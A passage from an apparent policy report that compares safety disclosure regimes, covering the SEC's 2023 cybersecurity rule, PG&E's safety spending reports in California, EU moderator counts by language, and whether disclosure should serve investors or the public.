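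The SEC may not be able to make this change alone, because Congress required in section 1503 that the data go in companies' periodic reports. The effect of the change would depend on why the law worked. Investors who ignore the table in a 10-Q would lose little useful information, and companies could still report imminent danger orders on Form 8-K. But if managers respond because the figures appear in a report that investors read and executives certify, moving them to a separate form could weaken the incentive. The disclosure would then be more like MSHA's website, which was public for a decade before the Upper Big Branch disaster.

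A separate SEC proposal from May 2026 would let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S in place of quarterly reports, with the same required contents as the 10-Q, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option*. A mining company that chose this option would still publish its safety table in its periodic reports, but twice a year instead of four times. The four-day deadline for reporting imminent danger orders would stay the same.

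## The 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule

In July 2023, the SEC adopted a rule that requires companies to file a Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack they suffered was material. Mining companies have the same amount of time to report an imminent danger order, but their four days start when they receive the order. The 2023 rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. Neither requirement covers security spending, although the SEC's first draft came fairly close to the subject.

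### What the rule requires

The annual description falls under Item 106 of Regulation S-K and appears in the 10-K as Item 1C. According to the SEC's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), a company must describe:

- its processes, if any, for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, including whether it uses outside consultants or auditors and whether it monitors risks from its suppliers
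- whether these risks have materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition, or are reasonably likely to
- how the board oversees the risks, and which committee, if any, is responsible
- management's role, such as which managers are responsible, their expertise and how they stay informed

Most of the information the rule requires is about companies' conduct, and none of it has to be a number. A company with no processes for managing cybersecurity risks doesn't have to say so. The SEC reasoned that investors could infer this if the company reported a material cybersecurity risk but didn't describe any processes for managing it.

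Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact. Suppose a retailer discovers on Monday, March 2 that someone has copied its customer records, and concludes on Thursday, March 12 that the theft is material. Its report is due on Wednesday, March 18. The retailer may not unreasonably delay deciding whether the theft is material. If it doesn't yet know the impact when it reports, it must say so and amend the report within four business days of finding out. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure for up to 120 days in total if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety, and any longer delay needs the SEC's approval.

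The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a theft from the retailer's cloud provider could also require a report. The SEC pointed out that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by contracting out all its information technology.

### What the SEC cut from its proposal

The SEC's 2022 proposal would have made a company disclose whether and how it considered cybersecurity risks in its business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation. The SEC gave the example of a company that holds a lot of sensitive customer data and might raise capital to pay for better protection or staff training. Investors could then judge whether the company was likely to become more or less resilient. But a company could have answered without giving any figures, so even the proposal would not have required it to disclose a cybersecurity budget.

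| 2022 proposal | Final rule | Reason the SEC gave |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and procedures for managing cybersecurity risks | "Processes" for managing material risks | Avoids operational details that attackers could use |
| Prevention and detection, recovery plans, and changes made after past incidents | Dropped | Concerns about the level of detail |
| Role of cybersecurity risk in strategy, financial planning and capital allocation | Dropped, but companies must describe material effects on strategy | No separate reason |
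| How often the board discusses cybersecurity | Dropped | Simpler disclosure |
| Directors' cybersecurity expertise | Dropped | Managers run security, and the information may not be material for every company |

The SEC gave three general reasons for limiting the detail and numbers that the final rule requires companies to disclose. It agreed with commenters that extensive disclosure of a company's defenses could help attackers. It acknowledged that the rule might influence how companies manage risk, but said the rule's purpose was to inform investors, not to change companies' practices. It also declined to require any quantitative measure of cybersecurity risk because commenters had not identified a suitable one "at this time". Companies could still publish such measures voluntarily.

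The SEC did not apply any of these reasons specifically to capital allocation, so we can only infer that they explain the cut. The second seems the most likely, because a company that has to explain how security enters its capital planning may feel pressure to plan the way its competitors do. The third would apply more directly to a budget figure, but the SEC gave it in response to requests for measures of risk and of how well security systems perform, and a budget measures neither.

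One commenter thought that disclosing governance and risk management would burden companies and have limited value for investors. This view is sometimes misattributed to the SEC as a fourth reason. The SEC trimmed those disclosures but kept them because it considered them important to investors.

### When companies disclose what they spend

Some security spending was already subject to disclosure. In 2011, SEC staff advised companies to tell investors if an attack had led them to materially increase their spending on protection. In 2018, the SEC added that the cost of ongoing cybersecurity efforts could be relevant to management's discussion of results under Item 303. But a company whose security spending is steady and small relative to its profit could follow this guidance for years without disclosing the amount.

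JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has voluntarily disclosed its cybersecurity spending. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote in his letter to shareholders for 2018 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it in some way. That was less than 2% of the bank's $32.5 billion profit, so it was probably immaterial on size alone. Four years earlier, the bank had expected to spend about $250 million a year. Readers cannot tell how much of the increase paid for new protection and how much came from counting more existing work as cybersecurity.

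### The case against publishing security budgets

The usual objection is that attackers would use the figures to choose victims. A single total reveals much less than a list of security tools, since it doesn't show which systems are weak. But if every company had to publish one, attackers could rank companies of similar size and start with those that spent least. The SEC acknowledged a version of this problem in its rule, noting that uniform disclosure might make companies with weaker processes easier to find. JPMorgan's example doesn't refute the objection, because publishing a very large budget may deter attackers, and the companies at risk are those that would never volunteer the number.

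The ranking would also often be wrong. Consider two online retailers with the same sales. The first runs its own servers and spends $20 million a year on security. The second rents computing from a cloud provider, whose price includes protecting the servers, and spends $8 million on security itself. The second may be just as safe, but it would rank lower because its cloud bill doesn't list security separately. The SEC was able to bring cloud providers' systems into its rule by writing "used by" into a definition, but that wording would not show how much of a cloud bill pays for security.

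If hackers then break into the first retailer and it raises its budget to $35 million, its highest reported spending will come just after its worst failure. A reader who took the increase as a sign of care would be misled, as they would be if a plant spent more to catch up on years of neglected maintenance.

A published budget could also distort what companies buy. One commenter on the 2022 proposal warned that companies might hire cybersecurity experts for their boards at the expense of their actual defenses. If companies had to publish a spending figure, they could similarly buy products that clearly count as security and neglect cheaper measures, such as deleting customer data they no longer need. There is no direct evidence on this, because no comparable set of company budgets exists to study.

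The objection about comparability is the strongest of these. The danger from attackers depends on how much detail companies publish, so a regulator could reduce it by collecting the figures confidentially, but that would not make the two retailers' budgets comparable.

### How informative are the annual descriptions?

The SEC found that about 73% of domestic companies filing a 10-K already included some cybersecurity disclosure in 2022, but scattered it through different sections. The rule put this disclosure in one place and required digital tags so that software can extract and compare the text. Companies first had to comply in annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2023.

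The law firm Gibson Dunn found significant variation among the cybersecurity disclosures of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies (*Cybersecurity Disclosure Survey of Form 10-K Cybersecurity Disclosures by S&P 100 Cos*, 2024). Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) analyzed 3,440 Item 1C disclosures from 2024 and measured their quality by length, redundancy and specificity. Quality varied mainly with a company's size, financial performance, auditor quality, exposure to cybersecurity and litigation risk, and the practices of its peers.

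The influence of peers suggests that some companies consult one another's filings when writing their own, which is how standard phrases spread. The link with auditors is more surprising, because auditors give no opinion on this part of the report. Better auditors may encourage more careful disclosure generally, or more careful companies may hire better auditors. The study measures the text of the disclosures, and a company with mediocre security can still describe it in specific terms if it has good lawyers.

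The SEC cited two studies of whether cybersecurity disclosures made before the rule predicted breaches. One found no statistically significant relationship between how specific a disclosure was and whether the company later had an incident. The other found that companies that described their processes were less likely to announce a breach later than companies that used more general language. The first result somewhat eases the concern that specific disclosures help attackers. The second suggests that descriptions of what companies do can be informative, although it doesn't show that publishing them prevented any breaches.

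The SEC cautioned that the two results might not hold under the new rule. When companies had more freedom to choose what to say, those with good processes had more reason to describe them. Now that every company must address the subject, those with weaker processes may use the same language, and the difference between the two groups could disappear.

### The first incident reports

Before the rule, companies that disclosed a breach did so an average of 80 days after discovering it, according to 2021 data that the SEC cited. The median was 56 days. The SEC expected Item 1.05 to lead to more reports and earlier ones.

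Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that 26 companies had disclosed an incident under the item by February 11, 2025, nearly 14 months after it took effect. The SEC had counted 35 Form 8-Ks reporting material incidents in 2022, when no such item existed. The comparison is rough, because 8-Ks before the rule did not always say whether an incident was material. But Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found far fewer filings than the growth in ransomware and other attacks would suggest, and said companies gave only the bare minimum of detail.

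In many of the early reports, companies used the item for material incidents to announce that an incident had not materially affected their finances or operations. Less than 10% of the incidents disclosed in the first year included a description of a material impact, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). Some of these companies probably filed as a precaution, before they knew how serious the attack was.

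In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01, the item for voluntary disclosures. Companies seem to have followed this guidance. Of 41 that disclosed incidents from April 2024 onward, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). The law firm also found that recent reports, especially those under Item 1.05, said more about which systems and data the attackers had reached. Investors can now take the choice of item as a signal of whether a company considers an incident material, which was less clear in the early filings.

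The absence of a filing is harder to interpret, because a company that hasn't filed may still be deciding whether a known incident is material, or may have wrongly decided that it isn't. The SEC was therefore too optimistic when it argued that, barring extraordinary circumstances, investors can assume such a company hasn't known of a material incident for more than four business days. The company may also not have noticed the attack, since companies took an average of 42 days to discover a breach in 2021. Mine safety disclosure avoids most of this uncertainty because an inspector, not the company, issues the citation.

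Investors do seem to care about the incidents themselves. The SEC cited a study from before the rule in which share prices fell by an average of 0.84%, relative to similar stocks, in the three days after companies announced a cyberattack. The average loss was $495 million per attack. These figures imply that the companies were worth about $59 billion on average, so very large companies probably account for much of the dollar loss. One commenter objected that the fall was no bigger than an ordinary day's movement in a stock. Ordinary movements could explain a fall of that size after a single attack, but they largely cancel out in an average over many attacks.

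### SolarWinds and the campaign for repeal

The SEC's best-known cybersecurity case ended without a verdict. In October 2023 the agency sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security. Russian hackers had used the company's product to break into its customers' networks. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website. The statement described strong password and access controls, and the agency said internal documents contradicted it. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case.

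The case concerned statements made before the 2023 rule, but the surviving claim would have been a useful test for Item 106. It would have shown how far a court would go in checking a company's general description of its security against the company's own records. Companies still face liability for false statements in a 10-K, though the SEC's retreat may make them less worried about optimistic statements.

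Five financial trade associations want both parts of the rule repealed. They petitioned against the incident-reporting requirement in May 2025 and added Item 106 to their request in a letter of April 10, 2026. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that Item 106 gives too much weight to one type of risk and requires operational details. According to Free Writings, the associations say investors would still learn of material incidents through the SEC's general disclosure rules and Item 8.01. But those channels already existed before the 2023 rule, and disclosure was slow and inconsistent then.

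Attackers' behavior gives opponents of fast public reporting a better argument. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV said it had reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose an attack. The group had already found a way to use Item 1.05 as a threat, although it was not yet in force.

If the SEC keeps the rule, the associations want it to count only incidents that cause actual harm and only systems within a company's control. The SEC rejected similar requests in 2023. It pointed out that a company whose designs are stolen may suffer no loss until the thief sells them, even though the company can already foresee the damage. Limiting the rule to systems within a company's control would exclude many thefts from cloud providers from disclosure. Gharia notes that the associations also want protection from liability for forward-looking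 statements about cybersecurity.

Cost is a weaker argument for repealing this rule than for withdrawing the climate rule. One commenter estimated that the 2022 proposal would cost each company $22,300 to $37,500 a year after the first year. The SEC thought this was too high, partly because many companies already made similar disclosures. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of the SEC's estimate for maintaining the climate footnote. A company can describe its security processes without building a new set of accounting records.

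Commissioner Uyeda has suggested a milder change as part of the Regulation S-K review, streamlining Item 106 so that companies can give simpler descriptions, according to BCLP.

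## Reporting spending compared with reporting conduct and outcomes

Companies report hardly any numbers under the SEC's cybersecurity rule, counts of citations and deaths under the mining rule, and sums of money under the nuclear rule. The kind of figure worth reporting depends on the risk. Two regimes outside the table of nine add evidence on spending metrics. California's gas and electricity companies report how their safety spending compares with what the state approved, and large online platforms in the European Union report how many people they assign to content moderation.

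### What a spending figure can show

Spending reports can show a cut in safety work before it causes harm. If the owner of the hypothetical chemical plant cuts valve inspections, the cut appears in that year's accounts, though the neglected valve may not fail for a decade. An auditor can trace the spending to invoices and payroll, at least where safety and production don't share the cost. A regulator can also compare the spending with what the owner promised. If the owner said it would spend $12 million on safety and then spent $7 million, it either found savings or left work undone, and the regulator can ask which without knowing the right amount.

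A spending total is hard to interpret by itself, because a high figure may reflect waste or past neglect and a low one may reflect efficiency. If regulators or customers reward higher totals, a company gains by choosing the more expensive of two equally good safeguards. Some safety improvements also don't raise the total, such as when a supervisor finds a way to inspect twice as many valves in the same hours.

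Conduct metrics have a similar weakness. In *Travis Kavulla Opening Statement to California Public Utilities Commission on PG&E*, Kavulla warned that safety inputs are hard to measure directly and that measuring them could turn safety into a checklist. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) later dropped a proposed metric on records training after The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, pointed out that the data would not reflect how good the training was.

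Outcome metrics avoid these problems, but they work only where harm happens often enough to count.

### Five clean years at a dangerous plant

Suppose the chemical plant has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and a better-run plant has a 0.1% chance. If the years are independent, the chance of going *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the annual risk.

| Years | Chance of a clean record at 1% annual risk | Chance of a clean record at 0.1% annual risk |
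|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |

An observer who doesn't know which of the two plants is the dangerous one starts by giving each a 50% chance. After one plant has five clean years, the observer should still give it a 49% chance of being the dangerous one. After 30 clean years, the chance is 43%.

A clean five-year record rules out very little, since even a plant with a 45% annual risk would have a 5% chance of achieving one. At a plant with a 1% annual risk, the chance of a clean record would take 299 years to fall to 5%.

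Pooling data from many sites shortens the wait for evidence about accident risk. Among 300 similar plants that each have a 1% annual risk of an explosion, there is a 95% chance of at least one explosion within a year. Outcome metrics therefore suit mining, which has thousands of sites and many injuries. But a pooled rate describes the industry rather than any one owner, and it is little help where there are only a few sites or where even one accident would be unacceptable.

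Regulators can instead count smaller events that sometimes lead to disaster, such as gas leaks. These are common enough to give a usable rate, but the company usually finds and reports them itself. Until 2007, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gave managers bonuses if their crews reported fewer leaks, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to reinspect its entire gas distribution system, and the number of high-priority leaks crews reported each year rose nearly tenfold.

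### The San Bruno audits

On September 9, 2010, a large PG&E gas transmission pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes (KPBS, 2013). Overland Consulting, which audited PG&E for the CPUC, found that the company had diverted tens of millions of dollars from maintaining its transmission pipes.

In 2013 Overland reported on PG&E's smaller distribution lines, which carry gas to customers. According to KPBS, spending on these lines fell $50 million short of what the CPUC had authorized from 1999 through 2010. Overland could not say exactly where the money had gone but blamed ineffective management, according to Claims Journal. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on system improvements than it received from customers.

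Overland's audit found that PG&E had spent less than authorized on transmission and storage, but Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, prepared for the San Bruno investigation, covered 12 years of that spending and found that it had equaled or exceeded the authorized amounts. Brattle attributed the difference to methods and to deficiencies in Overland's audit. Even if Overland was right, an underspend does not show that spending the full amount would have prevented the explosion.

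### How California compares plans with spending

The CPUC approves a utility's spending in a general rate case, a proceeding once held every three years and now every four, and customers pay the approved amount through their bills. The CPUC then lets the utility move money between programs, because utilities prepare their estimates at least two years before they spend the money and new needs arise in the meantime.

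PG&E began filing spending reports in 2011, according to the CPUC's *Risk Spending Accountability Reports*. A 2017 state law requires utilities to tell the CPUC whenever they redirect money authorized for maintenance, safety or reliability. The current format comes from the CPUC's *Phase Two Decision Adopting Risk Spending Accountability Report Requirements* (2019). Utilities list authorized and actual spending for each program and, where they can, units of work such as poles replaced. They must explain a variance in any of these cases:

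- operating expense differs by more than $10 million, or by more than $5 million and 20%
- capital expenditure differs by more than $20 million, or by more than $10 million and 20%
- units of work differ by more than 20%

The first staff review, the CPUC's *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), shows why the program detail matters. Over 2014 and 2015, PG&E's safety-related spending was $7.99 billion, 1% below the authorized $8.06 billion. But it spent about $143 million less than authorized on replacing gas pipelines. PG&E said it had decided to replace leaking service lines, the small pipes that run to each building, instead of repairing them. It overspent by about $90 million in the category that includes those lines, which accounts for much of the gap.

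According to the same review, a utility that underspends its operating budget can keep the difference in the short term. Underspending on capital also raises profit at first but lowers it later, because utilities earn a return on what they invest. A utility therefore has a lasting financial reason to prefer new equipment to more inspections, even where inspections would reduce risk more cheaply.

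### What the variances meant

In 2024 PG&E spent $15.8 billion, 15.4% more than authorized, according to the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). That total covers everything from tree trimming to human resources. Within it, PG&E's operating spending on gas was $314 million, or 28%, below the authorized amount. Staff also examined individual programs:

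| Program | Authorized ($ million) | Actual ($ million) | PG&E's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing deteriorated power lines outside high-fire areas | 46.9 | 4.9 | It moved the money to more urgent work |
| Replacing deteriorated overhead equipment | 144.9 | 252.2 | Labor costs rose |
| Treating corrosion on exposed gas pipes | 0.3 | 9.5 | Jobs were more numerous and complex |
| Emergency preparedness | 196.5 | 41.1 | It recorded much of the cost under new codes |
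| Protecting gas pipes from excess pressure | 0 | 22.0 | It considered the work important, though the CPUC had refused to fund it |

The $155 million gap in emergency preparedness seems to be largely due to bookkeeping. Accounting also inflated the corrosion figure, because PG&E had started to treat shorter stretches of recoating as capital expenditure, which added 12 of the year's 23 jobs.

PG&E spent 74% more than the authorized amount on its overhead equipment program, but each replacement cost 91% more than the CPUC had assumed. The figures imply that PG&E replaced about 9% fewer items than the approved budget was meant to cover, although the spending alone would suggest that it replaced more.

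The power lines are the most serious case. The state's Public Advocates Office, which represents customers, told the CPUC that PG&E had underspent on this program by $101 million over five years. In 2024, it said, PG&E overspent by about $220 million on emergency replacements, which include failed lines. The office argues that neglecting planned work caused some of the emergencies. PG&E says it puts urgent needs first and relies on inspections to manage the remaining risk. The spending figures alone can't settle this, since storms also bring down lines. But an independent monitor found that PG&E was replacing only about half the miles a year that its own standards require, which supports the office's view.

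The CPUC's response was mild. Its staff asked how much of the money for line replacements had gone to each of the other programs, and PG&E did not say. The staff also asked when PG&E expected to finish the work, and PG&E declined to answer, arguing that the CPUC had earlier rejected a proposal to require action plans. The staff said PG&E had mischaracterized their request and recommended that it supply the information, but their letter imposed no penalty.

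Ava Community Energy, a local power supplier, complains in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the CPUC does not regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorized. The CPUC does audit some of this spending. In June 2026 it published an audit of PG&E's 2024 balancing accounts, which track costs that the company can later recover from customers or must refund to them (CPUC (2026)). It had also hired Crowe (2021) to compare PG&E's actual and planned wildfire spending with its approved funding. Such audits are feasible, but they do not routinely cover every program.

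In 2021 PG&E exceeded its authorized budget for clearing vegetation near power lines by 140%. An audit of whether PG&E spent the money would not show whether it spent the money well. Borden (2023), in testimony for The Utility Reform Network, notes that the company has to show such spending was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Deciding whether the spending was reasonable takes a hearing with expert witnesses.

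### Adding outcomes and estimates of risk

The CPUC's 2019 decision paired the spending reports with 26 safety metrics, such as fires started and serious injuries. The CPUC wanted leading metrics, which give warning before harm occurs. For example, the number of gas lines found to have been accidentally drilled through other pipes is a leading metric, and the number of explosions they cause is a lagging one. But only three of the 26 are mainly leading, because the CPUC thought the data were not good enough to support more. Utilities must also identify any metric that affects executives' pay and describe how they prevent bias in reporting it, which is sensible given PG&E's leak bonuses.

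In 2014 the CPUC planned a second annual report that would compare the benefits utilities expected from each safety program with the benefits they achieved. Spending figures omit this comparison, which has proved very hard to produce. In 2018 staff found that PG&E's risk scores lacked a reliable quantitative foundation, and the next year the CPUC postponed the report.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) requires utilities to present the consequences of an accident as a probability distribution rather than a single number. A distribution suits rare disasters because an average can make many small accidents look the same as one catastrophe. The estimates still depend partly on experts' judgment when a utility has few past accidents to learn from.

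The CPUC left enforcement for later. *The Public Advocates Office's Proposal on Risk Mitigation Accountability Report Enforcement Framework* (Cal Advocates, 2026) supports graduated responses, from warning emails to penalties, and would make shareholders pay for corrective work when a utility falls short.

### Moderators by language in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least every six months, the largest platforms must report the "human resources" they dedicate to content moderation for each official EU language, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*. This requirement measures spending in people instead of money. The platforms must also describe moderators' qualifications, training and support, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms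 from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, up from 6,287 in late 2023, according to Euronews (2024). It had six moderators for Estonian and none for Irish or Maltese. In an early report, X listed 2,294 moderators for an average of 115 million users, and fewer than 10% of the moderators worked primarily in a language other than English, according to the Daily Dot. X listed 81 for German, 52 for French, 20 for Spanish and two for Italian.

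The language breakdown makes these figures far more useful than a total. Two people probably could not review Italian posts properly on a platform of that size, however efficient they were. A zero for a language is harder to interpret, because TikTok says it covers at least one official language of every member state, and English is an official language in Ireland and Malta. Most Irish speakers can complain in English, but a moderator who reads only English cannot judge a threat written in Irish.

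Moderator counts are hard to compare across platforms because a platform may need fewer moderators if it has fewer posts or if its software removes more of them. A falling count for one language also doesn't necessarily mean less moderation work in that language. TikTok, for example, reduced the number of its English, French and German moderators while adding moderators it did not assign to a language.

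Researchers have had to add context to the reported moderator counts themselves. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the counts for six platforms with independent estimates of how much people post in each language. It found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English, and that millions of EU users on smaller platforms had no moderator for their national language. AlgoSoc compared the counts for eight platforms with 439 million records of individual moderation decisions, which platforms must submit to a public database.

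Early reports also varied widely in format and period. The EU has since imposed common templates, and companies had to publish the first harmonized reports by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The templates should help with comparisons over time, but a headcount still does not measure quality. INACH compared four platforms' earlier reports and found that X gave no meaningful link between the hate speech people reported and the posts it removed.

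### When disclosure changes behavior

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies in the US and elsewhere and found that they were frequently ineffective or even counterproductive. They explain this with what they call the action cycle. Disclosure works only if people notice the information, understand it, and change what they do as a result. The company must then notice that change, connect it to the disclosure, and find it worthwhile to improve.

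Restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, the opening case in *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009), comes close to the ideal for disclosure. Restaurants display an inspection grade at the door, where diners see it as they decide whether to eat there, and owners can see when they lose customers. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* describes a proposal that would work less directly. Hospitals would disclose serious medical errors, patients would choose safer hospitals, and managers would reduce errors to win patients back. This assumes that patients have a choice of hospital and time to compare.

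The safety regimes differ mainly in who can act:

| Regime | Who can act on the figure | What they can do | How the company notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decommissioning funds | Regulator | Require more money | Direct order |
| Imminent danger orders at mines | Shareholders | Sell shares | Share price |
| California safety spending | Regulator and customer advocates | Challenge spending plans | Letters and rate decisions |
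| EU content moderators | Regulator, researchers, journalists | Investigate or criticize | Official inquiries and publicity |
| EU Taxonomy operating ratio | Investors | Little, since they do not rely on it | Rarely |

California's electricity customers could do little with the figures because they cannot switch to another company's power lines. They depend on the Public Advocates Office, whose staff have the time to find a $42 million gap in a long spreadsheet and the standing to raise it in the next rate case. Users of a social network can leave, but the company would probably not know that they left because it had too few Estonian moderators.

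Fung and colleagues want disclosure to serve ordinary citizens above all. In the nuclear regime, by contrast, the main reader is a regulator that can give orders, so the regime's success is stronger evidence for enforcement than for publicity. For specialized spending data, disclosure to experts with power over the company would probably work better than disclosure to a large audience without that power.

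### Matching the metric to the risk

Where injuries are frequent and inspectors visit regularly, outcome rates and citations are the best measures to disclose. Disclosing them has the most evidence behind it, since safety improved at mines covered by the disclosure law, even if tougher enforcement explains part of the improvement. A spending figure would probably add little.

A spending metric works well on its own for a known future cost if the law also sets the amount required. The evidence is that the NRC has gotten reactor owners to close funding gaps, though sometimes by postponing decommissioning.

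There is no comparable evidence that any kind of reporting lowers the risk of rare catastrophes, and none will arrive soon, because a company can go years without a catastrophe whether or not its risk has fallen. The case for combining reports on spending, work done and outcomes therefore rests on argument. Planned and actual spending would reveal cuts early, units of work would show whether higher spending had bought more protection or merely cost more, and counts of leaks or near misses would give some sign of whether the work was effective. Each measure covers a weakness in another, provided that someone independent checks them. California's experience supports part of this argument, because the combination exposed five years of postponed line replacements, although it did not get the lines replaced.

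Content moderation is a different problem, because mistakes are common but people disagree about what counts as one. Staff numbers by language can expose obvious gaps in staffing, but to judge the quality of the work, regulators would need something like an independent review of a random sample of decisions in each language. This is a suggestion rather than a description of current reporting under the Digital Services Act, which relies mostly on platforms' own data, including how often they reverse a decision after a user complains.

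## Protecting investors or serving the public as the reason for disclosure

Who can act on a safety figure depends partly on why the law requires it. An investor rule covers information that affects the value of a company's securities. A public-interest rule covers information that affects people outside the company, such as its neighbors or customers. Lawmakers who choose between them also settle much of the practical design:

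| | Investor rule | Public-interest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that sell securities to the public | Anyone who runs the hazard, whoever owns it |
| Threshold | Materiality to a reasonable investor | Size of the hazard, such as a reactor's power or a platform's number of users |
| Unit | The whole company | The site, product or service |
| Who enforces it | The SEC, and shareholders who sue | A safety regulator, which may also control a license |
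| Small sums | Usually left out | Included if they bear on the hazard |

Real rules can mix the two columns, as the mine safety law does by putting figures for each mine in investor filings.

### A safety budget too small for investors to notice

A hypothetical listed vaccine maker has revenue of $4 billion, pretax profit of $600 million and a market value of $6 billion. One of its laboratories works with dangerous viruses, and the company spends $20 million a year to contain them. That is 0.5% of revenue and about 3% of profit, so an accountant who starts from a 5% threshold would probably call it immaterial. If the company halved the budget, its profit would rise by less than 2%.

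Suppose the cut raises the yearly chance of an outbreak from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and an outbreak would do $60 billion of harm. The expected harm rises by $120 million a year (0.002 × $60 billion), which is twelve times what the company saves.

A public-interest rule could require the laboratory to report its containment budget because of the viruses it handles. An investor rule with a fixed percentage threshold might also require this. At 1% of pretax profit, the level in the SEC's climate rule, the vaccine maker would have to disclose a containment budget above $6 million. But if a drug company with $6 billion of profit owned the same laboratory, the threshold would be $60 million and the company would not have to disclose the budget.

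### Could a rare disaster make the budget material?

Under the balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson*, an unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough. After the cut, the vaccine maker's shareholders face a 3 in 1,000 chance each year of losing their entire $6 billion. The expected loss is only $18 million a year, but a reasonable investor might well want to know about a hazard that could bankrupt the company.

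As with the chemical plant, this is a good argument for disclosing the hazard but a weaker one for disclosing the budget. The company itself would also judge the probability, with very little data.

Even fully informed shareholders might not object to the cut. They cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the cut raises their expected loss by $12 million a year and saves them $10 million. The other $54 billion of harm from an outbreak would fall on the public, whose expected loss rises by $108 million a year. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy would bear some of that loss through its other holdings, which may be one reason large investors ask for more disclosure than a single company's shareholders would need.

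### Should the SEC serve the public?

The Securities Act of 1933 lets the SEC require additional information that is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Lawyers disagree about how much the words "public interest" add.

Williams (1999), in *The securities and exchange commission and corporate social transparency*, argued that the SEC can require disclosure either to protect investors or to serve the public, at least in the proxy materials that companies send shareholders before a vote. Williams found from the history of the securities laws that Congress wanted to make companies more accountable to the public as well as to shareholders, and concluded that the SEC should require companies to report on their products, the countries where they operate, and their effects on workers and the environment. Williams thought this would serve both "economic"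 investors, who mainly want financial returns, and "social" investors, who also care about how a company behaves.

Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts that investors can represent everyone else's interests. Lipton (2019), in *Not Everything is About Investors*, points out that regulators, employees and local communities have long relied on securities filings because no other US law requires a general picture of a company. That picture is getting less complete as Congress and the SEC make it easier for companies to grow very large without filing. Reformers proposed general disclosure for the public in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, but both efforts ended in disclosure for investors.

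People who want social information from securities filings have to present it as relevant to profit, which can distort what companies report. Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, therefore proposes a separate disclosure system for all large companies, with size measured by assets, employees and revenue. It would cover subjects such as environmental impact, working conditions and customer safety.

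Critics of a broader SEC role question both its legal authority and its expertise. Vollmer (2021), in *Does the SEC Have Legal Authority to Adopt Climate-Change Disclosure Rules?*, concluded that the SEC could not adopt such rules without a new law. Rose (2021), in *A Response to Calls for SEC-Mandated ESG Disclosure*, objected that proposals for environmental and social disclosure were too vague and hid disputed questions such as what a corporation is for. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, Rose also asked whether the SEC was competent to write such rules. *SEC Should Mandate ESG Disclosure* recommends limiting any mandate to matters that directly affect a company's cash flows.

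The point about expertise is a good one when the SEC has to invent the measure, because its staff could not say what counts as virus containment or whether $20 million is enough. Expertise matters less when another agency has already defined the data, as MSHA had for mine citations. Lipton's separate system would avoid the dispute over the SEC's authority, but Congress would have to create it.

### Double materiality in the European Union

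Lipton's model is the EU, which put both purposes into one law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). Under its "double materiality" test, a company must report on a topic if the topic affects its finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. The company judges a possible harm by how likely it is and how severe it would be, including how many people it would affect and how hard it would be to reverse.

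Under this test, the vaccine maker would probably have to report on the danger of an outbreak even if its shareholders had nothing to lose. It might still not have to publish the $20 million, because the detailed standards the EU adopted in 2023 require companies to disclose the funding for an action plan only when the plan needs significant spending.

In February 2026 the EU exempted about 80% of the companies covered by the CSRD and postponed its deadlines, according to the SEC's proposal to withdraw its climate rule. Companies above the Omnibus I size limits still apply double materiality.

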